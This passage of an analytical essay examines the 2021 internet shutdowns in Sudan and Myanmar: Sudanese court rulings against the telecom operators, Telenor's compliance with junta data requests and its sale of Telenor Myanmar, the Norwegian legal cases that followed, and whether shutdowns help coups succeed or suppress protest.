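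The companies may have been entitled to reconnect only eight numbers. Global Voices describes the ruling as an order to reconnect the complainants' SIM cards, in which case reconnecting those eight would have fully complied. Other reports describe an order to restore service generally, and Mirghani called the companies' response "a deception of the law". The ruling's quoted wording could mean either the subscribers who sued or all subscribers.

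In either case, the eight numbers showed how precisely the operators could control access. A mobile operator's central equipment identifies every SIM card, so engineers can exempt chosen subscribers from a block or give them a separate APN. The operators used this ability to obey a judge, but they could as easily have used it to keep officers and officials connected during a shutdown. This would be selective denial, cutting a service for opponents while keeping it for oneself.

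On 11 November Abdellatif asked the companies to explain why the internet was still off. According to Euronews, he repeated the order to Zain, MTN and Sudatel and added the fixed-line company Canar. This time he clearly meant it to cover every subscriber in the country. The order was provisional, pending a decision on compensation. Mirghani urged all internet users to submit their own claims.

The regulator responded the same day with a circular from its director-general, El Sadig Jamaleldin, instructing the operators to keep the internet off until further notice. According to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan's internet blackout persists despite Khartoum court orders*, he reasoned that the commander-in-chief had issued the shutdown decision under the state of emergency, that it concerned national security, and that it "is above all other decisions". The circular cited three provisions of the 2018 telecommunications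 law. Article 6(j) makes the TPRA responsible for protecting national security and Sudan's higher interests in telecommunications. Articles 7(1) and 7(2)(a) concern the state's obligations in security and defence, which the TPRA must protect in coordination with the competent authorities and the licensed companies.

As CIPESA and Global Voices quote them, these articles set out duties and don't mention shutting down a public network. The closest provision is Article 77, which lets the TPRA close a wireless device or station that breaks the law or the regulations, but nobody had alleged that the operators' masts broke the law. Jamaleldin's argument therefore depended mainly on the claim that Burhan's decision outranked a court's. That claim was hard to reconcile with the transitional charter, which, according to an activist quoted by SMEX, made court decisions binding on government bodies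 and telecom companies.

On 14 November, in his third ruling, Abdellatif rejected Zain's reasons for not complying and confirmed that the order covered all subscribers. The operators had also argued that the second ruling did not contain the word "immediately". They probably cited the regulator's decision as their defence. Global Voices reports that they "appealed the TPRA's decision" and lost, but an appeal would have meant asking the court for what it had already ordered.

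For nine days after the first ruling, the operators had contradictory orders from a court and a regulator, and they obeyed the regulator, the TPRA, which licensed them. Soldiers had reportedly been in their control rooms, and the judge had so far threatened them only with damages. The military also controlled the authority responsible for enforcing court decisions, according to Sudans Post. Shahad Abdelrahman, a legal adviser, told Global Voices that some judges had joined the strikes against the coup. She expected the shutdown to make little difference to the proceedings because the courts still worked on paper.

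On 18 November the court ordered the detention of the heads of three telecom companies until they restored the internet to all subscribers. Service began to return that afternoon. None of the reports from that day mentions anyone being arrested.

### Did the warrants bring the internet back?

CIPESA states without qualification that a court order ended the shutdown. It concludes that courts should hold telecom executives personally liable, because the warrant restored internet access after earlier orders had failed to. SMEX is more cautious, reporting that one of its sources in Sudan thought the detention order might explain the return of internet access.

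The timing supports them. CGTN's *Sudanese court orders detention of telecoms chiefs until internet restored* (2021), a Reuters report carried by the Chinese state broadcaster, appeared at 2:56 pm Khartoum time. Cloudflare saw traffic begin to rise after 3 pm, and NetBlocks saw mobile connections recover from about 4:30 pm, so the warrants came before service returned. Tomé and Azevedo found that Zain and MTN recovered before Sudatel, which returned at about 8 pm. A member of the Sovereign Council chaired Sudatel's board, so the company's managers may have had less to fear from a civilian judge. The delay could also have a technical cause.

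There is good evidence, though, that the operators had the government's permission. NetBlocks notes that Sudan's state news network announced the return of service. The EastAfrican's *Sudan restores partial internet service* (2021) reports that the authorities authorised the operators to turn on limited services, although it traces the decision to the court's orders. The court had ordered full service, but several providers blocked social media when the internet returned. They would have had no reason to do this if they were simply obeying the court rather than the army.

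According to Global Voices, a 2020 TPRA regulation already required operators to act immediately on the regulator's blocking requests and to give it access to the control screens of their filtering systems. They had to ignore anyone else's requests unless there was a court order. OONI's tests found WhatsApp blocked on Zain and MTN but available on Canar, and Telegram blocked on MTN but available on Zain and Canar, so the operators seem to have applied the blocks separately, as providers did in Myanmar. VPNs could get around these blocks, though they had not worked against the shutdown itself.

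The army's reasons for keeping the internet off had also changed by 18 November. Opponents had called mass marches for the 13th and the 17th, advertising them with leaflets and text messages. On the 17th the authorities cut even more of the network, and security forces killed at least 15 people, according to Sudanese Professionals Association figures cited by SMEX. NetBlocks dates the restoration to the next day. If the army had planned to restore access after that march, it would have done so at about the same time without any warrants.

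Foreign governments were pressing the army too. By 14 November the US Agency for International Development had called the shutdown an explicit violation of citizens' rights. Molly Phee, the senior US diplomat for Africa, had just finished a two-day visit in which she met Burhan, and she condemned the killings of the 17th. There is no evidence that she or anyone else obtained a promise about the internet. The shutdown was also costing the telecom companies alone at least $6 million a day, according to Al Jazeera, and the state was losing revenue.

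The internet came back three days before Burhan signed the 21 November deal that returned Hamdok to the post of prime minister, so the signing can't have prompted the restoration. The army might still have restored service to help the negotiations along, but a week earlier Reuters' political sources had seen no progress in the indirect contacts between the two men.

The warrants probably determined the day, or even the hour, that service returned, but the army had to consent. It had ignored three rulings without visible consequences, and it could have told the police not to arrest anyone. By 18 November the march was over, foreign governments were angry, and the operators' managers could tell the regulator that they faced detention. The warrants may have given the army a convenient way to back down while appearing to respect the courts. The best test of CIPESA's account would be when the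 TPRA withdrew its circular. The account would be wrong if the TPRA did so before the judge signed the warrants.

It is also unclear what brought back social media. On 24 November the general court in Khartoum ordered the operators to remove all restrictions, and NetBlocks confirmed that day that social media and messaging services were working on every major provider. The order came three days after the deal with Hamdok, whose return as civilian prime minister was also a reason to lift the blocks. In this case the court order is the slightly more likely cause, because the blocks outlasted the deal and ended on the day of the ruling.

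### What the operators said

The operators said very little in public during the shutdown, and Reuters could not reach them for comment on 11 November. Most of their known arguments were made in court, where they said that soldiers had given the order, that the regulator had confirmed it, and that a ruling did not include the word "immediately". None of them is known to have published the directives it received, whereas Telenor did so for two weeks in Myanmar.

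MTN Group's *Transparency Report for the year ended 31 December 2021* counts 3,370 requests from Sudanese authorities that the company fulfilled and none that it declined. MTN notified affected subscribers ten times. The report lists the laws and authorities that applied to MTN in Sudan but omits the army and the emergency law, which were both central to the largest shutdown of the year. It does list the General Court, whose order MTN had failed to carry out for a week. The figure of zero declined requests is therefore accurate only if MTN did not count court orders as requests, or counted late compliance as compliance.

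MTN also lists its licence agreement with the TPRA, and such agreements are important to the companies' defence. Business Report (2025), a South African business publication, explains that an operator's contract with the government or regulator typically obliges it to suspend service on instruction. The article discusses an investigation by the group Open Secrets into MTN's role in shutdowns in Sudan and four other countries. If MTN's Sudanese licence contained such a clause, its duty to obey the TPRA conflicted with its millions of customer contracts, which, on Abdellatif's reading, required it to keep customers connected.

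MTN could have left Sudan. It abandoned its Syrian business in August 2021 because of the authorities' demands, and Sudan brought in only a little over 1% of the group's revenue. MTN Group's *Transparency Report for the year ended 31 December 2022* (2023) argues that withdrawal would itself violate human rights in countries where MTN is the only communication platform. This hardly applies to Sudan, where Zain had many more customers and Sudani almost as many. A better argument for staying would have been that a buyer might obey the army more readily, but that was unlikely given how readily MTN had obeyed in 2021.

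The same document acknowledges that the timing of shutdowns has created suspicion about the official reasons for them and the role of service providers. It also says that security forces use shutdowns "to prevent potential violence and public disorder", but on 17 November 2021 the security forces were responsible for much of the violence.

Less is known about the other companies. Zain made the defence that the judge rejected on 14 November, but Zain's detailed reasons are not public. The order of 11 November also covered Canar, but the detention order of 18 November applied to the heads of only three companies, presumably the mobile operators. Canar was a small fixed-line provider, so it mattered less to a shutdown aimed at phones.

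### Shorter shutdowns in 2022

Abdelrahman told Global Voices that lawyers had obtained a written undertaking from the internet providers not to switch off the internet again, though she had yet to see any result. The rulings and the undertaking did not stop further shutdowns. On 25 December 2021, two months after the coup, mobile internet went down for about 16 hours ahead of planned demonstrations. NetBlocks recorded cuts of about ten hours on 30 December and 2 January, and a similar one on 6 January. NetBlocks' *Internet disrupted in Sudan on anniversary of military coup* reports more cuts during protests in June 2022. On the coup's first anniversary, Zain, Sudatel and MTN were all down from 9:50 am to 6:15 pm, according to Kentik data in The Record's *Internet is shut down in Sudan on anniversary of military coup* (2022).

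These shutdowns lasted only from morning to evening, too short for a lawsuit to interrupt. In 2021 the first ruling came 15 days after the coup, which was fast for a court. A judge could still have awarded damages afterwards or punished the companies for breaking their undertaking, but there is no report that one did. The short shutdowns also let the authorities disrupt a march without keeping banks and ports offline for weeks.

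The litigation may have discouraged long shutdowns, since the army imposed none lasting several weeks in 2022. But the cost of the first one and the usefulness of one-day cuts would explain this equally well. CIPESA's comparison with other African countries shows that even a temporary success was unusual. Courts in Cameroon, Chad and Uganda dismissed challenges to shutdowns. A Zimbabwean court found one illegal in 2019, but on procedural grounds. West Africa's regional court ruled against Togo in June 2020 and awarded the applicants two million CFA francs, about $3,400, for a shutdown that had ended almost three years earlier.

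## What became of the companies that ran Myanmar's networks?

Myanmar had no known court case like Sudan's, so any resistance had to come from the operators. Telenor had a written procedure for judging orders from the authorities, and for two weeks it published the orders it received. It then stopped publishing them, gave customers' phone records to the army, and in March 2022 sold its Myanmar business to a buyer whose local partner allegedly had military ties. Norwegian police are now investigating Telenor, and former customers are suing it. Ooredoo, another operator, left Myanmar in 2024.

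### Telenor's procedure

Telenor's staff considered whether each directive had a legal basis, how it would affect human rights, whether it was necessary and proportionate, and whether the company could make it public. In a 1 March 2021 update, Telenor (2021) added that it required orders in writing.

The most detailed account of what happened inside Telenor comes from its opponents. *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*, published by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that supports the customers' lawsuit, describes the company's internal protocol for requests from authorities. A risk assessment team in Myanmar assessed requests in writing and had to pass any that infringed human rights or had no legal basis to a similar team at headquarters in Norway. The protocol also seems to allow a committee, and even the chief executive, to consider a request, but the claimants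 don't know whether any request got that far.

The legal test was unlikely to stop many orders, because Section 77 was so broad that most had some legal basis, at least for anyone who accepted the army's ministry as the lawful authority. The remaining tests were human rights and proportionality. According to SOMO, Telenor's own assessors found that some requests would infringe the rights of the people concerned, and the company complied anyway. The assessments are now part of the case against Telenor.

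To protect its staff, Telenor stopped updating its published list on 14 February, ending the only part of the procedure that helped outsiders. The internal assessments continued until the company was sold. Telenor also kept publicly criticising the shutdowns. In March it protested to the regulator about the loss of mobile data, and in April it backed the Nordic embassies' call to restore the internet.

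The public list covered only shutdowns, blocks and one order to restore service. Anyone with a phone could already tell that mobile data was off, but customers had no way of knowing that the army had asked for their call records. The extent of those requests became public in 2025, when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported on them.

### The demand for interception

The army also wanted to listen to calls as they happened, and the spyware that operators had been ordered to install before the coup would let it do so without the companies' help. In a May 2021 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Taipei Times (2021), sources said the army could use the spyware to listen to calls, read text messages and emails, and track users' locations. Two industry executives, one of whom had only been briefed on the plans, said the civilian communications ministry officials behind the orders were former military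 men, according to Burma News International, which carried the same investigation.

In ordinary interception, officials send the operator an order, its staff enter the target's number, and the network copies that person's calls and data to a monitoring centre. The staff can at least read the order and object to it. With direct access of this kind, officials can enter the numbers themselves without sending an order, so the operator has nothing to assess under a procedure like Telenor's.

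Some surveillance predated the coup. Coconuts' *Myanmar junta bars telecom execs from leaving country* cites a report by the magazine Frontier that the ministry had a police team, set up under the elected government, to monitor calls and social media. The team reportedly had software that began recording when it recognised words such as "protest" and "revolution". The army took over the police, the ministry and the interception orders, whatever the elected government had intended.

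After the coup, the authorities pressed the companies harder to activate the interception system, three telecoms sources told Reuters. Two sources said officials had repeatedly warned the companies not to discuss it publicly. The authorities also barred telecom executives from leaving the country. Reuters could not establish how widely the technology was being used.

Sanctions made it harder for Telenor to comply with this demand. The European Union had restricted the supply of interception equipment and services to Myanmar in 2018, and Norway applied similar limits through its Myanmar Regulation. Telenor risked breaking Norwegian law if it switched the system on and reprisals against its staff if it refused. MGR Online's *องค์กรเพื่อความยุติธรรมยื่นฟ้อง “เทเลนอร์” กล่าวหาเปิดเผยข้อมูลลูกค้าพม่าให้รัฐบาลทหาร*, a Reuters report in Thai, says Telenor sold its Myanmar business to avoid breaching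 EU sanctions while the junta was pressing it to activate surveillance technology.

Telenor's critics say it had already helped with state surveillance by then. ScandAsia's *Norwegian rights groups file police complaint against Telenor over Myanmar operations* reports a claim by Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, that Telenor had installed and maintained equipment for the state surveillance centre, which came under military control after the coup. SOMO calls the surveillance technology that Telenor handed over "active", which is hard to reconcile with the report that the junta was still demanding activation. Both could be true if Telenor had been running an ordinary interception system for the elected government and the army wanted direct access as well, but no public document settles the point.

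### The sale of Telenor Myanmar

On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that it would sell its whole Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor put the implied enterprise value, which also counts debts and similar obligations that stay with the business, at about $600 million. M1 had to pay $50 million at the start, less than $3 for each of the network's roughly 18 million customers, and could pay the rest over five years. Such a low price suggests that Telenor was in a hurry and had few buyers to choose from.

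The sale needed the approval of Myanmar's authorities, which gave the army a say in who bought the network. Justice For Myanmar's *Norwegian government must urgently stop Telenor Myanmar sale* (2022) cites documents, seen by the news outlet Myanmar Now, indicating that a local conglomerate, Shwe Byain Phyu, would become the majority owner after the junta intervened. The statement describes the conglomerate as linked to the military but is inconsistent about its share, since it also calls the buyer "half-owned" by a military-linked company. The authorities eventually approved the deal, which closed on 25 March 2022, and the network later took the name ATOM.

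M1 was buying shares in Telenor Myanmar, so the company kept its servers, equipment and customer records, including names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and locations. The sale changed who could give orders about this data without anyone having to copy it.

In 2021, SOMO filed a complaint against Telenor on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society organisations, under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Ko Ye, a human rights defender and Telenor customer, asked the company to delete his data before it left Myanmar. Telenor refused, according to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*. Jørgen Rostrup, the company's head of Asia, explained in a statement on its website: "We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data and break the law."

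### Ooredoo's exit and the new owners

Ooredoo announced in September 2022 that it would sell its Myanmar business to Singapore-registered Nine Communications, in a deal it valued at $576 million. It completed the sale in 2024. Ooredoo is a Qatari company and did not have to follow European sanctions, so sanctions can't fully explain why both foreign operators left. The interception orders went to the country's operators generally, and the economy was weak, so any foreign owner had reason to sell.

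| Operator | Main owners at the coup | Main owners after the sales |
|---|---|---|
| MPT | Myanmar state | Myanmar state, now under military rule |
| Mytel | army-backed company, Viettel, local firms | unchanged |
| Telenor Myanmar, later ATOM | Telenor, majority-owned by the Norwegian state | Shwe Byain Phyu and M1 Group |
| Ooredoo Myanmar | Ooredoo of Qatar | Nine Communications |

All four operators had obeyed the nightly shutdowns under their old owners, so the army did not need these sales to cut the internet. The change of ownership mattered more for surveillance and accountability. Telenor had a headquarters beyond the army's reach, a home government that enforced sanctions, and shareholders and journalists who could question it. It still handed over data, but these ties abroad made it reluctant to switch on the interception system, and they are why a Norwegian court can now hear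 a claim from customers in Myanmar. Customers will find it much harder to sue ATOM outside Myanmar over anything that happened after March 2022.

### Staying, refusing and leaving

In 2021 Telenor's case for staying in Myanmar was that people needed the network to get news and to reach doctors and banks during the pandemic. A foreign operator could also protest, ask for orders in writing and record its objections. The case weakened during the year because Telenor was carrying out orders it could no longer publish. If it had stayed much longer, it would also have had to decide what to do about the interception system.

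Telenor says it could not refuse to give the junta user data. Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026) quotes its statement that refusal could, in the worst case, have led to imprisonment, torture or the death penalty, and that "We could not play Russian roulette with the lives of our employees." Telenor also argues that the law required it to hand over traffic data and that the junta alone is responsible for how it treats citizens.

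The threat was real, since soldiers had forced technicians at gunpoint to turn off the internet on the first day. It is harder to say how the army would have responded if Telenor had refused a single data request, because the company never refused one. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, report for NRK that Telenor has admitted it never refused the junta's demands. *Norway telecom giant under fire for alleged role in Myanmar junta crackdown*, in The News International, reports the claimants' figure that Telenor complied with 96% of data requests. Both accounts could be true if Telenor had no data to give in the remaining cases, but neither explains the gap. The reported case of a company that resisted an order offers little guidance, because it is not known which order the company resisted.

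Critics point out that headquarters took part in these decisions and that its managers were in no danger. SOMO claims that the team in Norway recommended complying with several requests referred by colleagues in Myanmar. Headquarters' involvement matters for legal responsibility, but it doesn't fully answer the defence, because employees in Yangon would still have had to deliver any refusal that the team in Norway recommended.

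The defence is weaker for decisions Telenor made before the coup, such as how long to keep call records and how to prepare for a change of government, because these didn't require anyone to defy a soldier. The army had ruled Myanmar for half a century, but Telenor has said that it was not prepared for a coup. Ove Kenneth Nodland, who chairs the Norwegian section of the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), told NRK that he would expect such a large and professional company to have a very clear plan, according to Dagens PS's *Telenor-skandalen*. Even before the coup, Myanmar's law and Telenor's licence limited what the company could refuse an elected government. But an operator can't hand over records that it lawfully deleted years earlier.

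Leaving Myanmar ended Telenor's own part in the surveillance, but its customers had to stay. In *What telecoms leave behind when they exit a country*, Zhang (2026) argues that selling a telecom company differs from selling a factory because the buyer gets systems and data that can expose the movements of millions of people. Zhang judges a company's exit by whether it minimises further harm, and concludes that Telenor's did not. The article doesn't show that a safer buyer was available, or that the junta would have approved one. Closing the network would have cut off 18 million people, and the army could have seized the equipment anyway.

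The question will come up again, because Telenor has been withdrawing from the rest of Asia too. It merged its Malaysian and Thai businesses with local competitors and finished selling its Pakistani business at the end of 2025.

### The proceedings in Norway

The first finding against Telenor came from Norway's contact point for the OECD guidelines, which is not a court and does not award damages. On 11 December 2025 it concluded that the company had not carried out adequate human rights checks, either while operating in Myanmar after the coup or when leaving. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit (re sharing customers’ data with Myanmar’s military government)* presents this as the outcome of SOMO's complaint.

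The criminal case began on 19 December 2024, when Justice For Myanmar and ICJ Norway filed a complaint alleging sanctions breaches between 2018 and 2022. The authorities rejected it. Campaigners refiled it in October 2025, after NRK's reports, and added an accusation of aiding crimes against humanity.

On 15 September 2026 police searched Telenor's headquarters outside Oslo. *Myanmar-saken* (Andersrød, 2026) reports two investigations. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, suspects Telenor of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving customers' historical traffic data to the regime between the coup and the sale. PST, the police security service, suspects the company of breaking sanctions law. Telenor is *siktet* in both, the Norwegian term for a formal suspect. English-language reports sometimes translate this as "charged", but it comes before any indictment. Telenor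 said that no individuals were suspects or under investigation.

PST's case concerns the sale itself. According to the police statement in Dagens PS's *Husrannsakan hos telejätten*, the business Telenor sold included surveillance equipment covered by sanctions, and Telenor did not have the necessary permit from the foreign ministry. The sale was meant to keep Telenor from breaching sanctions, but if PST is right, the sale breached them. If Telenor had applied for a permit, the Norwegian government, its majority owner, would have had to approve or block the transfer.

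Espen Hjelmeland Hanken, the prosecutor at Kripos, has accepted that Telenor was in a very difficult situation. But he argues that the law still limits what a company may do, and that the threshold for pleading necessity in such a serious case is high. The outcome may depend on what Telenor knew when it complied. Documents obtained by NRK, including Telenor's own analyses, reportedly indicate that 500 customers risked arrest if Telenor released their data.

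The civil case began on 8 April 2026, when a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, filed a class action at the Asker and Bærum District Court. The non-profit is claiming €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared. The claimants know of at least 1,253 phone numbers, which would bring the claim to about €11.3 million. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) explains that the class is opt-out. Affected customers therefore belong to it unless they withdraw, and the total could grow as lawyers identify more of them.

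The suit includes separate claims for financial loss on behalf of two men. The army asked for the call logs of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament, on 31 October 2021. SOMO reports that Telenor Myanmar supplied them although it had concluded that this would probably lead to his arrest. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and in July 2022 his widow, Tha Zin, read in a newspaper that the authorities had hanged him. Aung Thu, an activist, was already in custody when the army asked for his data in September 2021. He was re-arrested at the prison gate in October as he was about to go free, and later received a five-year sentence under terrorism laws.

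The order of events supports the claimants but doesn't prove that the phone data caused either arrest. Telenor disputes any link between its handling of data and particular abuses. Aung Thu told Reuters that the data came up in his interrogation and trial, but in SOMO's account he says he saw no evidence in court. Both trials were secretive, so the claimants may never be able to show what the judges relied on. This is a bigger problem for the two individual claims than for the class action, which seeks compensation for the disclosure and the distress it caused.

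On 17 September 2026, two days after the police search, the district court ruled that the class action could go ahead. Telenor has appealed, arguing that the case does not meet the legal conditions for a class action. Jan Magne Langseth, the customers' lawyer, accused the company of presenting itself as a defender of human rights while working to stop the court from hearing the case on its merits.

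The Norwegian state's role is also in dispute. Parliament's oversight committee opened an inquiry in December 2025 and asked for the government's correspondence with Telenor. Digi.no's *MDG vil tvinge næringsministeren til å overlevere Telenor-dialog om Myanmar* reports that the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, refused three times, arguing that disclosure would damage trust in the state as an owner. In April 2026 the committee asked the Auditor General to investigate. In October a customer complained that the Norwegian authorities had failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business. He complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether Norway follows European single-market rules.

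## Did the shutdowns help the coups succeed?

Both armies would probably have taken power even with the internet on. In each country, the commander-in-chief led the coup and the army detained the civilian leaders within hours, so a shutdown was at most a precaution. The later cuts had mixed effects on protest. Crowds in Yangon grew during a cut in February 2021, but the longer loss of mobile data from mid-March probably made protests rarer. In Sudan, huge crowds marched without a connection, although the shutdown seems to have weakened a strike a week later. The shutdowns also failed to keep either army's killings secret.

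A shutdown can help a coup by stopping rivals from coordinating before the army is in control, by keeping crowds small in the following weeks, or by hiding what soldiers do to those crowds. The evidence differs for each.

### Coups and expectations

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why about half of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 failed. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of the book, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed joined the side they expected to win and said their politics had little to do with the choice. Singh therefore rejects the earlier view of a coup as an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Singh also rejects the view of a coup as a small battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, because soldiers in a coup are reluctant to fight their own colleagues.

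Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Suppose a few units rebel at night. Some commanders will join once they believe several others have, while more cautious ones will wait until the coup looks certain to win. If all of them can find out how few units have moved, the coup may stall. Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey or how social media may have fundamentally changed the future* points out that plotters who restrict information at this stage gain time to look strong, and may prevent the government from doing the same.

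This is why plotters seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The announcement may be a bluff, but every officer who believes it has a reason to join, and enough of them can make it true. Singh also said that plotters should shut down the stations they are not using, in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* after Turkey's failed coup in July 2016. An internet shutdown applies the same tactic to phones. It can silence the other side, but the plotters still need another way to spread their own message.

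Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, because generals have more influence over what the rest of the army hears and believes. He thinks civilians play a small role and that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup the army supports.

### The first hours in Myanmar and Sudan

On Singh's account, Min Aung Hlaing and Burhan needed a shutdown less than most plotters do. Officers in both countries knew that the head of the army supported the coup, because he was leading it and said so publicly. In Sudan, the most likely armed rival was the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that later went to war with the army, but in October 2021 it was on Burhan's side. ARTICLE 19 reported that both army and RSF soldiers fired on protesters after the coup.

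The arrests also removed the people best placed to rally resistance. A detained prime minister can't address the country even if the phones work. The shutdown could still have kept a politician who escaped arrest from rallying resistance, or a general with doubts from finding out what his colleagues were doing. There is no public evidence that either person existed.

The timing in Myanmar suggests the army did not expect much trouble from rivals. About half the country's networks stayed reachable on the morning of the coup, all four mobile operators were coming back online by the afternoon, and people could use Facebook for two more days. Generals who feared a counter-coup would have had good reason to keep the networks down through the first night.

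Sudan's shutdown was more severe, and NetBlocks reports that phone calls also failed to connect. Even so, footage of security forces surrounding Hamdok's home emerged on the first morning. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a union-based protest group, called people into the streets, and protests broke out in several cities. The army could not hide the coup for even a day, but it kept control of the government. This fits Singh's claim that the officers' expectations matter more than the public's.

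Outsiders can't tell whether the shutdowns helped the coups succeed. Myanmar's army cut the internet and took power on 1 February 2021, and Sudan's army did the same on 25 October, but both might have succeeded without the cuts. Messages between officers or the plotters' plans might show whether any commander hesitated and what he would have learned from a working phone, but neither army has published such records.

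### Turkey in 2016 and Gabon in 2023

The attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 shows how the precaution might help a coup. The plotters captured the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce their takeover, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free. He made a FaceTime video call to the Ankara bureau chief of the private channel CNN Türk, who put him on air from her phone. An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes the call as the point when the plotters began to lose momentum. Crowds surrounded their tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. The plotters evidently did not control the mobile networks, or did not use that control, since the video call got through.

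Reviewers disagree about what this means for Singh's theory. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* lists Turkey among several coups that failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster. Orbach thinks that a single broadcast can no longer decide a coup in a country with many channels, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss crowds. Singh answers that the Turkish plotters carried out his method badly. Their statement was anonymous, so no general had visibly staked his life on it, and they shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken.

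Singh's argument is the stronger one about the phone call. He distinguishes a message that reaches many people privately, as on Twitter, from a broadcast, which also lets viewers know that others have seen it. Erdoğan's call worked because a television channel broadcast it. Cutting mobile data might have stopped him, but so might getting soldiers to CNN Türk an hour earlier. The plotters would have needed neither if they had captured him, as the armies in Myanmar and Sudan captured their main targets.

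Orbach's other objections are reasons to be cautious about applying the theory to 2021. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data end in 2000, before most people had a mobile phone. Singh said in 2016 that the question of social media was still unsettled.

In Gabon, the government ordered a shutdown that ended up benefiting the plotters. President Ali Bongo's administration cut the internet at the end of the August 2023 election. Officers overthrew him four days later, and service returned the same day. The new rulers had reason to expect public support, so they had little to fear from restoring the network. But because the internet was still off when the officers moved, Gabon is not a clear example of a coup without a shutdown. Bongo had also cut the internet nightly for about a month after the disputed 2016 election, and he stayed in office that time. The difference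 in outcome suggests that his army's loyalty mattered more than the network.

### How often coups bring shutdowns

National shutdowns are much more likely on the day of a coup, but this doesn't prove that they help coups succeed. Bischof and colleagues estimated that a country's probability of having a shutdown was 0.286 on the day of a coup and 0.001 on other days, an almost 300-fold increase. The increase was 16-fold for elections and ninefold for protests.

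The ratio is less precise than it looks. The data contain only seven coups, and 0.286 is two sevenths, so the estimate evidently depends on two coups that coincided with a shutdown. The other figure, 0.001, is rounded. The true value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which would put the ratio between about 190 and 570. The general finding still holds, since shutdowns on two of seven coup days would be very unlikely if coups and shutdowns were unrelated. One of the two coups was almost certainly Myanmar's. Sudan's is not included because the data end on 1 August 2021.

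More importantly, the study measures how often shutdowns happen on the day of a coup, which doesn't show whether they help the coup succeed. To test that, researchers would have to compare the success rates of coups with and without shutdowns, and seven cases are far too few. Even with hundreds of cases, the comparison could mislead. Plotters who can send soldiers to every operator before dawn probably have more of the army behind them than plotters who can't, so they would succeed more often even if the shutdown did nothing. Researchers would also need to know who ordered each shutdown, because a government under attack can order one too.

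### Crowds and strikes during the cuts

The record is more complete for the weeks after the coups. The table shows the state of the network and what happened in the streets on the most important days.

| Date | Network | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 6 February | mobile data goes off during the morning | about 20,000 people march in Yangon |
| Myanmar, 7 February | service returns in the afternoon | at least 150,000 people join the largest protests in Yangon |
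| Myanmar, 14 March | cuts at night only | security forces kill at least 65 people in the Yangon suburb of Hlaingthaya |
| Myanmar, 24 March | mobile data off all day | people across the country stay at home in a "silent strike" |
| Myanmar, 27 March | mobile data off all day | security forces kill at least 107 people nationwide |
| Sudan, 30 October | mobile data off | mass marches against the coup |
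| Sudan, 7 November | mobile data off, phone calls unreliable | a two-day strike begins with limited support |
| Sudan, 17 November | many of the remaining fixed lines also off for several hours | security forces kill at least 15 people |

The internet cut of 6 and 7 February did not stop the protests. Yangon's crowds grew about sevenfold while most people were offline, and marches spread to cities across the country, though the protests might have grown faster with the internet on. International Crisis Group concluded that the early, temporary cuts had little impact. Political Violence at a Glance's *Digitally Fueled Civil Resistance and Repression in Myanmar* judges that the blocks on social media seemed only to delay the growth of protest.

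Sudan's march of 30 October took place on the sixth day of a far more complete shutdown. The New Arab's *Sudan internet outage, phone cuts complicate anti-coup protest movement* (2021), a Reuters report, says that hundreds of thousands of people turned out in two demonstrations, one before the coup and one after it. It gives no separate figures, so the two crowds cannot be compared. The second was still clearly enormous, and its organisers had to assemble it without the internet.

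A week later the same groups called two days of strikes and civil disobedience, and the response was weaker. On 7 November traffic in central Khartoum was lighter than usual, but people were out in the streets. Some medical staff went on strike and others worked normally. One resident quoted by The New Arab blamed the shutdown, saying some people had never heard about the strike. There are other plausible reasons. Strikers lose wages, and shops and some banks had just reopened after nearly two weeks of paralysis. Security forces were also breaking up gatherings, including a teachers' sit-in where they arrested five people.

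Still, a strike may depend more on communication than a march does. People can join a march when they hear it pass their door, but workers deciding whether to stay home need to have heard the call and to believe that their colleagues have heard it too, or they risk being the only ones absent. Singh describes the same coordination problem among officers. Myanmar's silent strike emptied streets across the country nine days after the army cut mobile data, so the problem can be solved without it.

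The marches in Sudan did not undo the coup. They may have helped bring about the 21 November deal that returned Hamdok to office, but he resigned in January while the protests were still going on. A longer shutdown in 2019 had also failed to keep Sudan's generals from having to make concessions. Carnegie Endowment (2019) interpreted that shutdown, which followed the June massacre in Khartoum, as a last-ditch attempt to break the protesters' momentum and buy time. It did limited wider damage because only 31% of the population was online, and it was well aimed because the most active internet users were often the protesters. Yet a month after the shutdown ended, the military council signed the charter that obliged it to share power with civilians.

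### Do shutdowns shrink protests or spread them?

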